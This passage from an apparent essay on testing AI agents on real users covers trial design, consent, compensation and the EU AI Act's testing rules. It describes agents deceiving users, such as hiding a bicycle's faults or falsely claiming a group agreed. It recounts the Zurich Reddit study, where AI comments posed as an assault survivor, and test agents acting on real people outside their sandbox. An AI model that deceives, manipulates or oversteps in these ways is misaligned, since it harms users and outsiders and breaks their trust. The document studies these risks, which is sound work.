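Checking repeatedly for a difference between the models requires a stricter threshold. If the service checks the data five times and stops whenever p is below 0.05, its chance of a false alarm rises from 5 to about 14 per cent. A rule by the statistician Stuart Pocock keeps that chance at 5 per cent by requiring p to be below about 0.016 at each check. The service may reasonably stop on weaker evidence of harm than it would need to conclude that Model B is better, since pausing a launch usually does less harm than misleading hundreds of buyers.

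### Adapting the trial to one agent with several users

If the service books holidays for flatmates, it randomises flats instead of towns. Each flatmate privately records their budget, available dates and ranking of several trips before seeing what the others want. The agent also has different opportunities to defect. It might tell one flatmate that everyone else has agreed when they haven't, reveal somebody's budget to win support for a plan, or break a promise because another flatmate complained more forcefully.

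The service scores the final trip against each person's private ranking. It also checks what the agent told each person against the agent's conversations with the others. A flatmate who loses out to another still counts as a user, so the outsiders are people such as hotel owners and other guests, whom the agent might harm by holding several rooms and cancelling late.

Deals no longer come in groups of 20, so the trial may need far fewer bookings. If each flat makes one booking and flats don't affect one another, about 680 flats per model would be enough to distinguish defection rates of 10 and 15 per cent. Counting the three flatmates as independent cases would overstate the evidence, because one false claim about what the group had agreed could mislead all of them.

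## Consent, harm and the law of testing on real users

In the invented resale trial, the service would use a new model in 67 towns, and that model may mislead people more often than the old one, Model A. If the defection rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent, about 67 of the 1,340 deals in those towns would contain a defection that Model A would have avoided. The service can't rule this out beforehand, because the purpose of the trial is to find out whether it happens.

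Testers cannot tell everyone exactly what they are looking for. A buyer who reads that the seller's agent may hide faults will check the gears before paying, so the trial would measure how the agent behaves among unusually wary buyers. Some people who could lose, such as buyers without an account who answer a listing, never agreed to anything. Harm can also reach people with no connection to the market. In July 2026, agents that the UK AI Security Institute was testing with live internet access took unsanctioned actions toward real people and organisations outside the test, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

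### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts to see whether they could change people's minds. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than a thousand comments. Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers at least read each comment before posting it. The bots claimed to be, among others, a survivor of sexual assault and a trauma counsellor. The people they argued with were counterparties who didn't know they were dealing with an agent.

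An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the project in 2024. The work on online forums was one of the project's four studies, according to a university spokeswoman cited in the Washington Post (Ho, 2025). But the university's statement in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* says that the committee's assessments are only recommendations and that the researchers are responsible for what they do.

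The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. The moderators called the experiment psychological manipulation, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. iAfrica reports that the researchers' instructions to the models falsely stated that the forum's users had given informed consent. If so, the researchers had considered consent and deliberately made a false claim about it.

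Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. The researchers decided not to publish.

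In a draft of their paper, the researchers claimed that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judged by how often people marked their view as changed. They also said that nobody on the forum had raised the suspicion that AI wrote the comments. Testing whether people would suspect AI required some secrecy, but neither finding required inventing a history of sexual assault. The invented identities also made the finding about persuasion harder to interpret. If a comment persuades readers partly because they believe a survivor wrote it, its success can't be credited to the model's arguments alone.

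Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the study unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, though their title shows they don't oppose experiments as such. The team could have asked the moderators to invite members to a study in which some comments over the next few months might come from AI. Members who joined might have looked out for bots and noticed more of the AI comments, but the team could have published its results.

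### A concealed comparison among colleagues

Anthropic also hid its comparison of models from the participants in Project Deal until they had completed the survey. This did much less harm than the deception on Reddit because people exchanged goods only in a market where everybody had the stronger model, so no participant lost money to a colleague with a better agent.

The participants didn't know which of the four markets Anthropic would honour, so they had a reason to take each of them seriously. Other testers could copy this arrangement, but it works only while participants don't know the rule for choosing the market. If they expect the tester to honour the market without weaker agents, they can ignore the rest. Employees may also find it harder than customers to refuse their company's experiment.

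### Consent without full disclosure

People can agree to a range of conditions without knowing which one they will get. The resale service could tell its users that their town will get one of two models at random, that one may bargain worse or be less honest, and that they will learn after the trial which one they had. This notice would be accurate without drawing attention to hidden faults or delivery slots in particular. But people who agree may be more trusting than those who refuse, so their results may not hold for everyone.

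Refusing to join a trial doesn't protect a user from being harmed by it. Suppose that 40 per cent of a town's users join a trial of the misleading agent from the bicycle sale, and the rest refuse and keep the candid one. If users meet at random, someone who joined gains €80 in the 60 per cent of deals made with people who refused, and €30 in deals with others who joined. That averages €60, the same as everyone gained before the trial. Someone who refused gains €60 from others who refused but only €20 from those who joined, an average of €44. Those who refused therefore lose €16 per deal, and the service would miss this harm if it recorded only the volunteers' results.

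The service could let people who refuse deal only with one another, but both groups would have fewer bicycles to choose from. It could also leave out towns where many people refuse, which would make the trial less representative. Members of a tennis club could vote on whether to try a new booking agent. A vote is better than testing the agent secretly, but members who voted against it would still have to compete with it for courts.

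Debriefing means explaining afterwards what the researchers did and why. It corrects false beliefs and gives people a chance to withdraw their data, but withdrawals can bias the result. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 deals contain a defection. If users withdraw the data from 30 per cent of those deals but only 5 per cent of the others, 70 defections remain among 925 deals, and the measured rate drops from 10 to 7.6 per cent. The service should report how many people in each group withdrew and how far their data could have changed the result. Debriefed users may also be more suspicious in the next trial, especially if the first one misled them.

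### Paying for harm and undoing it

When the seller's agent hides the slipping gears, the buyer gains €20 instead of €60, so full compensation is €40. If this happened in 15 per cent of the 1,340 deals with Model B, the service would owe about €8,000. The service can't wait for complaints, because people with a weaker agent may never notice what they lost.

A promise to refund each person's loss could change the results, because users who know they will be refunded have less reason to inspect a bicycle or question their agent. The service can instead pay everyone in the worse-off group the group's average loss, so that careless users get no more than careful ones. But someone who loses €200 on a faulty washing machine may then receive only €10. A separate fund for large losses would help, and users are unlikely to rely on it if claims require evidence.

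Letting buyers return goods protects them well, but it also reduces what a seller gains from deception. In the bicycle sale, the seller gains €80 if her agent hides the fault and €60 if it discloses the fault. Suppose a share x of misled buyers return the bicycle, and she gains nothing from a returned sale. Hiding the fault then gains her €80(1 − x) on average, which is less than €60 once x is above 25 per cent. If the agent or its user takes this into account, the trial may show little deception, but deception may appear if the service later ends its returns policy, so the result applies only while the policy is in place. Returns also can't undo every harm, since an address may have leaked or another buyer may have gone elsewhere.

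A cap on the value of goods, like the €50 limit in the resale service's early stage, keeps every loss small, but the results may not hold for expensive goods.

Independent review interferes less with what users and agents do. The main threat to validity is that reviewers may remove the riskiest condition, so that the trial covers only mild ones. The Zurich case suggests that reviewers should be able to stop the trial, not just advise against it, and should see results while it is running. It also suggests that they should hear from someone who represents the counterparties, since the company and its users may both profit from an agent that misleads outsiders.

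### Releasing an agent without a test

Defenders of trials point out that an untested release is an experiment too. If the resale service moved all 134 towns to Model B at once, it would expose twice as many people to that model as the trial would. It would have no towns left on Model A for comparison, no rule for when to stop, and probably no compensation for users. Users who would object to being randomly assigned one of two models may accept such a release without complaint.

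The argument gives companies a good reason to run trials, but it doesn't mean anyone has consented to them. A seller who never agreed to Model B hasn't agreed to it just because the service might otherwise have imposed it on everybody. At most, the argument shows that releasing Model B to everybody also needed a justification.

The consent needed also depends on what risk the trial adds. If the service could responsibly release either model to everyone, assigning them at random adds little risk, and a clear notice with a way to opt out may be enough. If the tester instructs agents to lie as an experiment, the trial exposes people to something no planned release would have, so the tester needs their explicit agreement. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the Zurich researchers argued their work could help forums resist malicious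 bots. Such bots may well exist, but the study still exposed users to comments that nobody would otherwise have posted.

### The EU's rules for real-world tests

The European Union's AI Act has rules for testing AI systems on real people before they go on the market, but these rules apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Many of these systems are listed in Annex III, which includes those used in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment, according to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024). An agent like Luna, the shop manager in San Francisco, would probably fall under Annex III if it supervised staff in Europe.

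The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* reproduces the conditions for such a test. The main ones are:

- **Approval:** the developer submits a testing plan to the national authority that supervises the market. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out.
- **Time:** the test may last no longer than it needs to, and at most six months. The developer can extend it by another six after explaining why to the authority.
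- **Consent:** participants give informed consent beforehand. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. The only exception to consent is for some law-enforcement tests.
- **Reversibility:** people must be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
- **Oversight:** qualified people supervise the test. The developer reports serious incidents, and suspends or ends the test if it can't reduce the danger immediately.
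- **Liability:** the developer is liable for damage under EU and national law.

None of this replaces any ethical review that other laws require.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, participants must be given certain information before they agree, including the nature and aims of the test, possible inconvenience, how long they will take part, their right to refuse or leave, and how to have a decision reversed. They receive a dated copy of their consent. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141* adds that agreeing to the test is separate from any consent that data-protection law requires for using personal data.

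Article 61 doesn't explicitly require the developer to tell people which version they will get, so consent to a range of conditions seems possible. A cover story about the test's purpose would be hard to reconcile with the article, even with a debriefing afterwards. The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, and it isn't obvious whether this includes a counterparty who unknowingly bargains with the agent.

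The time limit also restricts what testers can learn. Even with the extension, a trial in one market would allow too few switches between models to study reputations that take months to recover. The requirement that decisions be reversible is hard to meet when people compete. An employer can reconsider an applicant whom an agent wrongly rejected, but may already have given the job to someone else.

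The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus (available on EUR-Lex). Article 60 now also covers high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of AI in another group of products, including vehicles and machinery. Their rules for these tests must include Article 60's provisions on consent, withdrawal, time limits and liability. The rules need not include its condition that decisions be reversible, perhaps because some actions, such as a car braking, can't be reversed. The Omnibus left Article 61 unchanged.

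It also delayed most duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in products. The testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. This gives companies an odd incentive to skip formal testing. Until December 2027, a company could release a hiring agent in Europe without meeting the Act's main high-risk duties, although other laws would still apply. A formal test of the same agent before release would seem to need an approved plan and everyone's documented consent. Lawyers could dispute even this, because the provisions defining high-risk systems are also delayed.

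Many consumer agents fall outside these rules. An agent that sells bicycles, books a holiday for three flatmates or reserves tennis courts isn't high-risk merely because it can mislead people or waste their money. It might be high-risk if it also judged whether a buyer was creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. Articles 60 and 61 deal with systems not yet on the market, so they don't seem to cover ordinary A/B tests of a product already in use.

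Other laws still apply to such agents, including those on consumer protection, data protection and fraud. The AI Act separately requires that people dealing directly with an AI system be told that it is AI, unless this is obvious. A company testing a selling agent in Europe therefore can't normally include a condition in which buyers believe a person is writing.

### Universities, companies and outside researchers

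University researchers usually need approval from an ethics committee. In the United States, the Common Rule governs research on people that federal agencies fund or conduct. It lets a committee waive consent if a study poses no more than minimal risk, couldn't practicably be done without the waiver and won't harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers should explain the study to participants afterwards. The rule also exempts some harmless behavioural experiments from most of its requirements. An experiment that deceives people about its purpose is exempt only if they agreed beforehand to be unaware or misled. This is similar to the notice that the resale service could give its users.

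A company that pays for its own trial generally doesn't have to follow the Common Rule. It can set up a review board voluntarily, but it chooses the members and can overrule them. Companies often rely on their terms of service for consent, and those terms may mention research only in general. Accepting them when opening an account is much weaker consent than agreeing to a trial in which one's agent may lie or lose money.

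Outside researchers face stricter ethical rules than companies do and have far less access. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give approved researchers data for studying certain risks to society. A resale service in 134 towns would be too small, and many companies that supply agents don't run such a platform. Even where the law applies, it gives researchers only records of what happened. To run a randomised trial, they need the company's cooperation in deciding who gets which agent, so they should secure the right to publish before they know the results. They should also ask for the original list of assignments, since a company that hands over only finished averages could leave out the towns that did badly.

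Researchers can send in test shoppers without the company's help, but this may break a platform's rules on false accounts, as the Zurich team's bots broke the forum's rules. A false enquiry also burdens a large retailer much less than a private seller, so researchers can test retailers' agents first. With private sellers, they can end the enquiry before agreeing on a price, or buy the bicycle.
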